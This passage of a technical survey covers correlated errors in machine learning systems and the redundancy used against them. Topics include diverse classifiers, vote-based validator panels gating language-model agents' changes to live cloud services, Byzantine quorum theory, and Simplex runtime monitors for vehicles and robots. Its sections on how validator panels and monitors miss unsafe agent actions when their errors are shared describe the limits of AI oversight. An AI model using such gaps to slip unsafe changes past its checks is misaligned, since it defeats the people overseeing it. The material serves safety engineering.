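For image classifiers, changing the training data seems to reduce the correlation between errors more than changing the design does. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) compares one ResNet-50 network with another trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a set of images with altered textures. These two had lower error consistency than two networks of different designs trained on the same images.

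The paper's suggested explanation is that datasets contain shortcuts, and that all sufficiently flexible models learn the same ones. If most training photos of cows show grass, for example, a model can learn to identify cows by the grass. Consistent with this, ResNet-50's errors were more like those of a vision transformer, a very different but also flexible network, than like those of BagNet-9, which can use only small patches of an image. The difference was small on one of the five test sets.

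*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) similarly found that the more two models' training methods differed, the more often only one of them was right on a given example. This happened least often when the models differed only in their random starting weights and most often when they were trained on different datasets.

Networks trained on the same faulty data can still make different errors. In *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data*, Chan, Narayanan and colleagues gave wrong labels to randomly chosen training images of traffic signs, then trained networks with different designs on the dataset. The networks usually did not give the same wrong answer. In one example with 30% wrong labels, four of seven networks still recognised a 70 km/h sign. With 50% wrong labels, four of the seven were wrong, but each gave a different answer, so a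 voter could have detected the problem.

Random label errors are spread across many wrong labels, so the networks don't learn a common mistake from them. If the labellers had consistently mistaken 70 for 20, all seven networks would probably have learned the same mistake.

A developer who divides the available data among three versions has less data to train each one, and Machida notes that developers in practice use all their data to train the best single model. Collecting new data in other places or seasons avoids this problem but costs more.

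### Different designs

Machida, in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, tested two ways of varying the design on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. One group combined a neural network with two other kinds of learning algorithm, a random forest and a support vector machine. The other combined the same neural network with a simpler and a larger one. All the models learned from the same images. The published overlaps make it possible to calculate how often at least two of three were wrong, which is when a majority vote can fail:

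| | Three kinds of algorithm | Three neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of each model | 109, 293, 296 | 109, 155, 89 |
| All three wrong | 66 | 29 |
| At least two wrong | 193 | 90 |
| At least two wrong, if independent | 15 | 4 |

Voting would not have beaten the best single model in either group. The errors of the three kinds of algorithm were closer to independent in relative terms, but two of the algorithms were so much weaker than the neural network that they often outvoted it when it was right.

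*Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch, 2023) trained 14 image classifiers and tested all 364 possible groups of three. Using different architectures gave the most varied outputs of the approaches compared, yet most groups did worse under majority voting than their best member. Averaging the models' scores worked better than voting. Groups that disagreed more also tended to gain less from being combined, probably because a weak model disagrees with a strong one whenever it makes a mistake that the strong one doesn't.

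They also trained models with a penalty for giving similar outputs, but this did not make the group more reliable on images with stains, lines or other disturbances. A different training objective, which balanced the group's accuracy against each member's, helped with three of the four disturbances they tried.

A larger step is to combine a learned model with hand-written rules. *SAH-Drive* (2025) switches between a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, and a learned one according to the situation. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, so on its own it stopped behind the obstruction at a roadworks site and an accident scene, while the combination got past. The combination also scored higher than planTF or Pluto alone. Some of this gain may come from adding a better planner, since PDM-Closed scored 92.84 and planTF 84.69 in the tests by Li and colleagues. Still, the inability to change lanes comes from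 the rules and not from any training data, so there is no particular reason to expect a learned planner to share it.

### Altered inputs

Machida also measured how much altered copies of the input help a single model, using 2,520 images of Belgian traffic signs:

| Input | Errors | Errors shared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 130 | – |
| Slight noise added | 142 | 127 |
| Shifted by two pixels | 605 | 109 |
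| Rotated by 20 degrees | 551 | 102 |

Adding noise corrected only three of the 130 errors. Shifting and rotating corrected more but caused hundreds of new ones. For 43 of the original errors, at least one of the four images gave the right answer, but a voter could not identify which. None of the changes corrected the three misclassified stop signs, and all four answers were correct for only 13 of the 45 stop signs.

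Disagreement can still serve as a warning, because an answer that changes after a two-pixel shift is probably uncertain. But it also causes false alarms, since the original answer was right on about 95% of the signs, while all four answers were right on only 66%.

Language models offer another way to vary the input, which is to change the instructions. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested this on competition mathematics by telling one model to use different strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. The researchers expected less correlated errors and a better vote, but the vote did not improve. They express the effect of correlation as the number of independent votes that N answers are worth:

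N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.3, eight answers are worth 2.6 independent votes, and no number of answers is worth more than 3.3.

### Different sensors

Different types of sensor have the clearest physical reason to fail separately. Darkness blinds a camera but not a radar, and a radar measures distance regardless of what the obstacle looks like. A trailer that resembles open sky in a camera image may still produce a strong radar echo.

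Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes a car with two complete channels, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Each builds its own model of the surroundings. The company compares this to carrying both an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. It also expects to need only tens of thousands of hours of driving data for validation instead of millions.

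That saving depends on the channels failing independently, and the company gives no measured rate of joint failure. It tested the channels in separate fleets, which can show how often each channel fails but not how often both would fail in the same scene. Measuring joint failure requires running both channels on the same journeys. Both channels also apply the same set of safety rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, so a gap in those rules could affect both.

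### Different developers

Buying models from different companies is an easy way to get different versions, but the effect on their errors is uncertain. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than two from different companies, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 points on HuggingFace. Both figures control for accuracy, and the HuggingFace figure also controls for architecture and other features. Average agreement on Helm was 60%, so choosing another company would remove only a small part of it. Sharing a base architecture increased agreement by 7.6 points on HuggingFace.

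The most striking pair on Helm was text-unicorn, from Google, and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer. Both were wrong on about 22% of all questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A buyer who relied on the company names would have counted them as independent.

Results from other studies differ on how much the model family matters. The study of numerical estimates found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that errors were more correlated within families for models that answer questions about images. Five models from one family with an error correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to only 1.1 independent votes by the formula above, but an ordinary vote counts them as five. The paper's remedy is to vote within each family and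 then give each family one vote. This works only if every family is right more often than wrong, and it doesn't help when the families are equally large.

Manrique and colleagues grouped their 15 models by how often the models chose the same option, and Claude Opus 4.5 ended up closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They conclude that similarity follows ability more than origin. However, they used raw agreement, which makes any two accurate models look alike because both are usually right.

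The fact that two models come from different companies is only weak evidence that they will fail differently. The companies may train on much of the same public data, start from the same published model, use the same labelling firm or copy each other's successful designs. Two car makers may even buy their perception software from the same supplier. A developer who wants models that fail differently therefore needs to ask how each was made, then measure how often they are wrong on the same realistic inputs.

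### What remains shared

Diversity cannot remove errors whose cause lies outside the models, such as an ambiguous task. Suppose people labelling training images are told to mark all pedestrians, but not whether a person sitting on a stationary bicycle counts. If most labellers leave such people out, every model trained on those labels will tend to ignore them. In the Colombian test, the questions that almost every model failed included an ambiguous one, one on a contested legal doctrine, and one with an answer option that contradicted itself by giving a penalty as "thirty percent (10%)". Adding a sixteenth model could not have settled the right answers to these questions. Someone has to define the task properly, as with the specification problems in N-version programming.

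Training can also reward the wrong behaviour. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists several shortcuts that earlier researchers found in learned planners, such as copying the human driver's previous action or relying too much on the car's current motion. In recorded driving, a driver's action is usually almost the same as it was a tenth of a second earlier, so a model that copies the last action will be right most of the time in training but will fail to brake when a trailer appears. Changing the network's architecture leaves the reward for copying in place, so the developer has to change the data or the training objective, for example by giving more weight to the moments when the driver's action changes.

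Finally, the input may lack the information needed for a correct answer. Two of the hardest Colombian questions referred to a government resolution that the models had not received. All 15 models failed one question and 14 failed the other, where the single correct answer may have been a guess among the four options. Likewise, a car's camera cannot see a child hidden behind a parked van. The car needs either information from another source, such as a sensor with a different line of sight, or a rule that makes it slow down wherever its view is blocked.

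## Does voting work for language models that act on live systems?

A language model that manages a cloud service by reading logs and issuing commands can usually wait while other models check its plan, whereas a car has to react within a fraction of a second. Suppose a disk that holds database backups is running out of space. The model finds a folder called "active", assumes it contains backups still in progress, and proposes to delete the contents. But the folder holds the only copies from which the database could recover. Ordinary checks let the command through because its syntax is valid and the model has permission to run it.

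*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) uses this example to argue that a panel of language models should have to approve each change to the live system by vote before it is executed. Telecommunication networks need a similar check. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes separate AI controllers that manage radio, computing and energy use at the same time. One may reduce capacity to save energy while another tries to increase throughput, so two changes that are reasonable separately can harm the service together. The paper adds that simulating a change predicts its effects but does not determine whether to allow it.

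### From proposal to execution gate

In Semantic Quorum Assurance, the agent cannot change anything itself. A proposal goes through five steps:

1. The agent writes a contract that names the target, the operation and the conditions that must still hold afterwards, such as the existence of at least one backup. It attaches its evidence, including the logs it read and its reasons.
2. The control plane, the trusted software that manages the service, rates the possible harm from 0 to 1.
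3. The control plane picks two, four or seven validators, with more for riskier changes. These are language models with fixed roles, such as security auditor or backup reviewer. The selection rules limit how many share a model family and how strongly the past errors of any two may correlate.
4. Each validator examines the proposal in isolation, with a read-only snapshot of the system. It signs a vote that is valid only for this contract, this evidence and the current version of the system's state.
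5. The execution gate, which alone can make changes, repeats the panel selection, checks the signatures and counts the votes. If anything is wrong, the system stays as it was.

The harm rating starts from the largest of several risks, including irreversibility and data sensitivity, so that a low risk of one kind cannot offset a high risk of another. Thin or outdated evidence adds uncertainty, which raises the rating. If the largest risk is 0.8 and the uncertainty is 0.25, the rating is 1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.25) = 0.85.

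Approvals count for more if they come from validators with a good record in the relevant field. The total must reach a threshold that rises with the harm rating. A validator in a critical role can also veto the change if its record justifies enough confidence in its vote.

### How well the panel worked

He and Yu tested the design on 370 invented scenarios, of which 120 were unsafe, and ran each one five times.

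| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| Agent reviews its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The mixed panel approved about two of the 600 unsafe proposals. Its median decision time ranged from 1.45 seconds for low-risk changes to 4.12 seconds for high-risk ones.

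The comparison probably overstates the benefit of mixing models, because the single-model panel used only a compact model, while the mixed panel could also use two frontier models. The roles also mattered a great deal. With generic roles, the panel approved 14.8% of unsafe changes. The scenarios came from templates for known hazards, such as deleting the only backup, and the panel had a reviewer assigned to check backups. A live service will also produce hazards that no role covers.

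The validators also share some of their input. They all read the evidence the agent collected, and their snapshots come from the same control plane, so an outdated measurement could mislead all of them, much as a frozen camera misleads three copies of a driving model.

He and Yu also simulated validators with more correlated errors. The mixed panel approved 0.1% of unsafe changes with uncorrelated errors, 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5, and 8.4% at a correlation of 1. High correlations are a realistic concern because *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models judging other models' answers was worth only about 2.2 independent votes.

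### Honest members who share a mistake

Distributed databases have a well-developed theory of voting with unreliable members, called Byzantine fault tolerance. It lets a group of at least 3f + 1 members reach a single decision even if up to f of them collude or send false or contradictory messages. For example, seven members can tolerate two faulty ones if every decision needs five votes. Any two groups of five share at least three members, and at least one of those three must be non-faulty. A non-faulty member never votes for two conflicting decisions, so the group cannot make both.

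*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) calls members "honest" if they follow the protocol. The theory assumes that honest members also check proposals correctly. That is reasonable if the check is a fixed calculation, such as whether an account holds enough money, but less reasonable if each member is a language model judging whether a deletion is safe. All seven could follow the voting rules perfectly and still approve an unsafe deletion, and the protocol would then ensure that every computer carried it out.

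Enlarging the panel may not protect it against shared mistakes. If one member may be malicious and five others may make the same mistake, counting all six as faulty in the formula gives a panel of 3 × 6 + 1 = 19 members. But if the twelve added members are copies of the original seven, they may make the same mistake too, and 19 would then be too few.

A proof by He and Yu shows that no rule based only on votes can guarantee a safe decision, because the same approvals could arrive whether the change is safe or not, and the rule has to treat both cases alike. A guarantee requires additional information, such as an exact check of the result, independent evidence, or a measured limit on how many validators will approve the same unsafe change.

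### How much voting weight can gather on one wrong answer?

That limit is the quantity He and Yu add to the classical theory. They call it e, the number of honest validators that may approve the same unsafe change, set so that the true number exceeds it only with a small chosen probability, such as 5%. A second limit, u, covers honest validators that fail to support a safe change because they reject it, abstain or answer too late. With N validators, of which up to f are malicious, the number of votes required, q, must meet three conditions:

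- q > f + e, so that an unsafe change cannot pass.
- 2q − N > f, so that two conflicting changes cannot both pass.
- q ≤ N − f − u, so that a safe change can still pass.

He and Yu illustrate this with invented values for seven validators, one of which may be malicious.

| Panel | e | u | Minimum q | Maximum q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven copies of one model | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Three model families | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

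No threshold works for the seven copies, because an unsafe change may pass if the panel requires fewer than seven votes, and a safe change may fail if it requires more than four. The mixed panel works with a threshold of exactly five.

Pairwise correlations between validators do not determine e. Suppose each of three validators wrongly approves 10% of unsafe changes, and any two of them both approve 2%. If all three pairs overlap on the same changes, the whole panel approves 2% of unsafe changes. If each pair overlaps on different changes, the panel never unanimously approves an unsafe change. The selection rule in Semantic Quorum Assurance uses only pairwise information, so it cannot distinguish these two panels.

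Adding copies of the model to a voting panel does not prevent failures that have a common cause. If a misleading log entry makes every copy approve an unsafe change in 1% of cases, the panel fails at least that often.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the best result so far for voting among copies. It used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. Voting among copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, produced the correct move every time.

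Each call to the model covered a single move. The model received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position. The system repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

If each sample is wrong with probability ε and all wrong samples agree, the wrong answer gains a lead of k votes first with probability

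ε^k / (ε^k + (1 − ε)^k).

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, taking the first answer would produce about 1,049 wrong moves over the puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes would reduce this to about one, and a lead of three to about 0.001. The calculation assumes that every move is equally hard. If the wrong answer is more likely than the right one at any step, requiring a larger lead makes failure at that step more likely.

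Errors varied between samples. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it got no step wrong both times. The system also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (word fragments) and asked again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Such answers were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. The main benefit was that the first two votes were both wrong on fewer steps. When the researchers instead kept long answers and repaired bad formatting, these double errors were much more common than they would have been if errors were independent.

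One step still needed 18 votes. The program listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but some samples mistook the first disk listed for the top one and so chose the same illegal move. However, they recorded different resulting positions, which split the wrong votes between two candidates and probably helped the right answer win.

The puzzle suits voting unusually well because each step has exactly one right answer, which follows from rules in the prompt, and the researchers supplied the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that some important tasks may not break down into such small steps. For example, whether to delete a backup depends on facts about the whole service.

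### Copies that fail together

Beaumaster and Schrater's *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (October 2026) reported much less favourable results from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. In their version, each player secretly follows one of two conventions. Under one, a colour hint means "play this card" and a number hint means "keep it"; the other reverses these meanings. Language models read the opening rounds of 250 games and inferred each player's convention.

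When three copies of a model acted as observers, all three were wrong about the same player 3.5 to 18.6 times as often as independent observers would be. Some of these errors were about players who had received no hint. For those players, the models usually chose whichever convention came first in the instructions. The table covers only players who had received a hint.

| Model | One copy wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong, if independent | Three copies are worth |
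|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.4% | 15.8% | 3.4% | 1.64 observers |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% | 1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 1.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 1.11 |
| Different Claude models | 17.4% | 7.5% | 0.5% | 1.48 |

The last column gives the number of independent observers, each as accurate as one copy, that would all fail together as often as the copies did. Opus made about a third as many errors as GPT-5.4-mini, but three copies of Opus still failed together more than half as often as three copies of GPT-5.4-mini. When one Opus sample misread a player, the other three did too 78% of the time.

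Letting Opus reason for longer did not help. At maximum effort it used 13 times as many tokens but was no more accurate on these players. Three copies were worth 1.10 independent observers. Different Claude models failed together less often than copies of Opus did, although they were less accurate individually. Mixing models removes errors specific to one model, but some players were hard for all of them.

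### Random and systematic error

Both results follow from Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning about input difficulty, with repeated samples in place of separately written programs. When there are two possible answers, extra votes help on inputs that a single sample usually gets right and hurt on inputs it usually gets wrong.

Suppose a model reviews proposed changes to a cloud service. It gives a wrong verdict one time in ten on 95% of the changes, and nine times in ten on the other 5%.

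| Samples in the vote | Wrong on the 95% | Wrong on the 5% | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 97.2% | 7.5% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 99.997% | 5.0% |

Voting over repeated samples removes random errors, which occur on inputs the model usually gets right, but not systematic errors, which occur on inputs it usually gets wrong. Here the overall error rate can't fall below 5%. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) notes that with more than two possible answers, the lowest possible error rate is the share of inputs on which the model's most common answer is wrong.

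This limit can be high. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), repeated samples settled on a wrong answer for 42% to 60% of a set of hard science questions. A calculation that treated all questions as equally difficult predicted at most 0.6% in three of the four tests. Unanimous answers can also be wrong. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), three extra samples all supported the original answer in four of a DeepSeek model's nine errors on trivia questions and in two of a Claude Sonnet model's eight.

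A vote to approve or reject a change resembles Hanabi more than the Towers of Hanoi. The evidence may be ambiguous, and with only two options, all wrong votes support the same outcome. It might help to ask validators a specific question, such as which backups would remain after a deletion. Mistaken validators could then give different answers, and software could compare those answers with the actual list of backups.

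Developers can estimate whether a model's errors are mostly random or systematic by running it twice on proposals with known answers. If it is wrong on 10% of them in each run, random errors would overlap on about 1% of the proposals, and fully systematic errors on all 10%. Such a test can miss rare systematic errors. Meyerson and colleagues found no repeated errors in their 10,000 test steps, but one step in the full run took 18 votes.

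## How does comparison with a reference state catch a plausible but wrong output?

A vote compares outputs only with each other, so a mistake that most voters share will pass. A monitor can catch such a mistake by also comparing the output with a reference state. For a vehicle, a useful reference is a prediction from basic physics of where a command will take it and whether it could still avoid a crash from there. A command of +2 is within the example car's permitted range, and three copies of the model may agree on it, but the prediction can still show that it leaves too little room to brake.

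### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. Its original purpose was to let engineers try out new, complex controllers safely on critical systems. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts:

- The high-performance controller does the job well but offers no guarantee of safety. Here it is the learned model.
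- The safe controller is the fallback. It is simple enough for engineers to analyse, and may be able to do little more than stop.
- The monitor decides which of the two is in charge.

The monitor checks whether the safe controller could still prevent harm if it took over after the learned controller's next command, so it does not need to work out the best command. The recoverable region is the set of states from which the safe controller could prevent harm. The learned controller stays in charge as long as the predicted next state is inside this region. If a command would take the system outside it, the monitor blocks the command and hands over to the safe controller while recovery is still possible.

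### Can the car still stop?

Suppose the example car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and the model commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² for the next 0.1 seconds. In the monitor's calculation, the safe controller then brakes at 6 m/s², below the car's emergency limit of 8 m/s², and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to act.

- During the command, the car travels 15 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.51 m and reaches 15.2 m/s.
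- Before the brakes act, it travels another 15.2 × 0.3 = 4.56 m.
- Braking to a stop takes 15.2² / (2 × 6) = 19.25 m.

The total is about 25.3 m, so the monitor rejects the command if the obstacle is 25 m away and allows it at 26 m. At 26 m, +2 is still a bad command, but the car can recover from it, and the monitor will reject the next one. The result is the same whether a flipped bit, a software fault or an error learned in training produced the +2.

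The monitor has to check the predicted state as well as the current one. At 15 m/s, the car needs 15 × 0.3 + 15² / 12 = 23.25 m to stop, so with the obstacle at 25 m it has 1.75 m to spare. A monitor that checked only the current state would let the command through. A tenth of a second later, the obstacle would be 23.49 m away and the car would need 23.81 m to stop. Even if the safe controller took over at once, the car would hit the obstacle at about 2 m/s.

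The answer also depends on the assumption that the car holds its speed while the brakes respond. If it kept accelerating at 2 m/s² during those 0.3 seconds, it would need about 27 m in total, and the monitor would have to reject the command at 26 m too.

### Three ways to find the recoverable region

On a straight road with one obstacle, speed and distance are enough to define the region. Most systems have more variables, and engineers use three main methods to calculate the region.

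A stability function, or Lyapunov function, gives each state a score that is zero at the target and keeps falling while the safe controller is running. If the score falls everywhere inside a boundary of equal score, the system cannot cross that boundary from within. For a balanced pole, the score might be (tilt/10)² + (speed/50)², with the tilt in degrees, the speed in degrees per second and the boundary at 1. A pole tilted by 6° and turning at 30° per second scores 0.72, so the safe controller can recover it. At 45° per second it scores 1.17, which is outside the boundary. This check takes very little computing time, but the boundary is an ellipse, and the full set of recoverable states rarely has that shape. Engineers have to fit the ellipse inside that set, so the check rejects some states that the safe controller could recover.

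Reachability analysis calculates every state the system could reach from a given set of starting states. The starting set is recoverable if every path from it stays safe and ends near the target. This method can trace an irregular region more closely, but it is slow. It also has to overestimate the reachable set at each step, and these errors build up.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, did the slow computation in advance for a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. Their program divided the robot's possible errors in position and heading into cells. It kept the cells from which the safe controller provably returned to the path, then split the others into smaller cells and checked those. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each setting of the safe controller.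 On the robot, the monitor only had to predict the next state and look up whether it fell in a stored cell. That took 0.028 ms on average and at most 4.13 ms, within a control cycle of 50 ms.

The result is in effect a verified lookup table. It has to round towards safety, which makes it more cautious. If a table for the car listed stopping distances only for whole numbers of metres per second, the monitor would have to round 15.2 m/s up to 16 m/s, for which the stopping distance is 26.1 m. It would then reject the command +2 with the obstacle at 26 m, because only 24.5 m would remain after the command. Jäger and colleagues reduced this caution by storing separate cells for different path curvatures. The monitor used only the cells for the upcoming bends, so a sharp bend elsewhere did not shrink the region.

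A barrier certificate is a function that is negative in every unsafe state and zero or positive in every starting state. It may fall as the system moves, but it must fall more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. A simple candidate for the car is its spare distance, which was 1.75 m before the command and would be −0.32 m after it.

Instead of switching controllers, engineers can also use a barrier certificate as a safety filter, which changes the command as little as possible to keep it safe. With the obstacle at 25 m, the filter would reduce the +2 command to about +0.87 and then require braking in the next cycle. Jäger and colleagues prefer switching, partly because a filter can turn on and off rapidly near the boundary, causing jerky control and wearing out the machinery.

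### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built two Simplex systems, one of which used a small neural network to balance a pole on a rotating arm. A monitor scored the state of the system with a stability function and switched to a safe controller if the score crossed 1. It returned control to the network only once the score fell below 0.1, so that the two controllers would not keep alternating. In a test with a strong push, the network drove the pole towards a fall, and the safe controller took over and steadied it.

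The monitor checked the current state, not the predicted one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the state one step ahead. They left the prediction out because computing time was limited and the ellipse was already conservative, and they report that the omission never caused a problem in their experiments.

The other system was a rover driving along a corridor, where it was hard to write equations for everything that might go wrong. Its monitor used zones based on lidar distances. The rover could drive at up to 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle zone, and had to stop in the inner zone. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle. In another test, the researchers doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack. The zones slowed the rover in the bends, and it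 finished the course without a safety stop.

In both systems, the network and the safety functions ran on the same chip, in separate virtual machines. The monitor could therefore keep working if the network's software crashed or responded late, although a fault in the chip could affect both. The tests show that the switch works, but were too few to estimate coverage.

### When the certificate is a neural network

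For complicated systems, developers sometimes train a neural network to serve as the barrier function. The network may contain errors, so someone has to verify it. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) tried this for a simulated satellite approaching another. An existing tool verified a network with two layers of eight neurons in 50 seconds and one with four such layers in 253 seconds. It reached no result after two hours for a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, but found a 16-layer network to be faulty within about six seconds.

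They instead verify only the part the satellite could soon reach. At each step, the monitor calculates a cone of reachable states from the current position and the limits on thrust. If the cone touches an unsafe state, the monitor checks the certificate's conditions along the boundary inside the cone. They ran this from 323 random starting states, with a new control step every 0.1 seconds. The monitor raised no alarms for the two small networks. For the other two, the table shows the number of runs in which it found a violation.

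| Lookahead | Network with 8 layers | Network with 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 5 | 5 |
| 8 seconds | 26 | 31 |
| 12 seconds | 63 | 68 |
| 16 seconds | 113 | 124 |
| 20 seconds | 164 | 181 |

A violation means that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite could go, but the satellite may not have been heading there. A longer lookahead therefore finds more defects, but it would probably also interrupt more runs that would have ended safely.

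The checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, but the guarantee requires every check to finish within one step, and an average does not show that the slowest one did. Henzinger and colleagues warn that checks may take longer near the boundary of the certified region, which is also where the fallback has the least time to act. The lookahead must also be two steps longer than the fallback needs, because each result arrives late and has to hold until the next. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a fallback that needs 3 seconds requires a lookahead of 3.2 seconds.

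### Comparing the prediction with what happened

A monitor can also compare its earlier prediction with the state sensors later measure. Engineers call the difference a residual. If the controller commands the car to brake at 6 m/s² for 0.1 seconds from 15 m/s, its speed should fall to 14.4 m/s. If the wheel sensors measure 14.6 m/s, the residual is 0.2 m/s, and the brakes delivered only 4 m/s².

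Residuals reveal faults in the machinery or in the prediction, but not a wrong decision that the machinery carries out correctly. If the model commands +2 when it should brake, the car speeds up exactly as predicted and the residual is zero. Residuals are still useful in a Simplex design because they test the assumptions behind the recoverable region. After measuring 4 m/s², the monitor could use that figure in its next stopping calculation.

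### Trying the command on a simulated plant

When there is more time, a simulator can run the command first. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Detection to Action* with language models handling faults in a chemical plant, such as a worn pump. One model call chose the operating state to aim for, and another chose which valves and pumps to switch on. A simulator then calculated how the faulty plant would respond, and ordinary software checked the result against the plant's limits and interlocks, which are rules that forbid dangerous combinations of settings. If the plan failed, the models received the reasons and tried again. If no plan passed in time, a safety system took over.

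On a module that mixes liquids from several tanks, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs without needing a correction, so its runs provide little evidence of how well the checks catch bad plans. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 51 of 60 runs. Its runs provide more evidence, because the published recovery rate of 80% implies that about 45 of them needed at least one correction. Its most persistent mistake was to switch on the main pump as well as the required equipment, even though that pump was faulty. Only five of ten runs with this fault succeeded.

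The average run took 33 seconds with GPT-4.1-mini and 41 with GPT-4o-mini, which may be acceptable for filling tanks but not for driving. The models controlled a simulated plant, so the study did not test what happens when a real plant behaves differently from its simulator.

In the backup example, software could likewise apply the deletion to a copy of the cloud service's storage records and count the remaining backups. Someone still has to write the rule that at least one usable backup must remain.

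### A simple check on learned perception

The stopping calculation needs the distance to the obstacle, which a learned model supplies in most self-driving cars. The original Simplex design is hard to apply here because a safe controller that could do everything driving requires would have to repeat most of the existing self-driving software, including the learned parts (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, *Synergistic Redundancy*, 2022).

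The checker only has to detect that something is in the way, without identifying it. A conventional program groups lidar points into objects by their geometry. An earlier analysis established that this program is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x when the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 m, the program would be certain to detect anything at least 0.45 m tall at 25 m, but only things at least 0.7 m tall at 50 m.

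This also limits the car's speed. If the car has to stop for obstacles 0.45 m tall, it must be able to stop within 25 m. With the braking figures used above, and ignoring the time the program needs, its top speed is about 15.6 m/s. Detection of shorter obstacles is guaranteed only at closer range, where the car may be going too fast to stop. The guarantee doesn't cover obstacles less than 0.2 m tall, such as a plank lying flat, at any distance.

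Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, tested a design of this kind in a simulator with TransFuser++, a learned driving model. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the model's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle in the lane. The car collided in all ten runs without the lidar check and stopped in time in all ten runs with it.

The guarantee holds only if the lidar works, and it covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. It therefore does not cover a pedestrian stepping into the road.

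### When the reference model is wrong

If the model behind the prediction is wrong, the monitor can allow an unsafe command. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s². After the +2 command, it needs about 35 m to stop. A monitor that still uses 6 m/s² will allow the command with an obstacle 26 m away, and the car will hit the obstacle at about 8.5 m/s (30 km/h), even if the safe controller takes over immediately afterwards.

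Jäger and colleagues measured how much such a mismatch matters. They first simulated their robot with the same equations they had used to calculate the recoverable region, and reversed the controller's steering for three seconds in each run. With a prediction one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead, the robot stayed within the 1 m limit in all 4,000 runs. They then used a simulator that included wheel slip and sensor noise, and finally the real robot. The table gives the largest distance from a circular path in any of their set-ups.

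| Prediction | Simulator with wheel slip | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

Predicting one step ahead was safe in theory but failed badly on the real robot. In the better simulator, predicting half a second ahead seemed to be enough, but on the real robot only 0.75 seconds kept every set-up within the limit. The failures at half a second all came from the set-up that could switch between two safe controllers, a slow one with a large recoverable region and a faster one with a smaller region. This set-up had given the main controller the most freedom in the ideal simulation.

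Predicting further ahead makes the monitor intervene sooner, which compensated for the missing physics. But the researchers found the right prediction horizon by trial, so the original proof no longer covers the real robot. In three runs on an outdoor track, with a neural network driving and a horizon of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path, though the researchers excluded the start and end from this figure. The safe controllers stepped in about once per run, for at most about a second. These runs do not show how the system would behave on ice or with a heavy load.

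### When the fallback is always in charge

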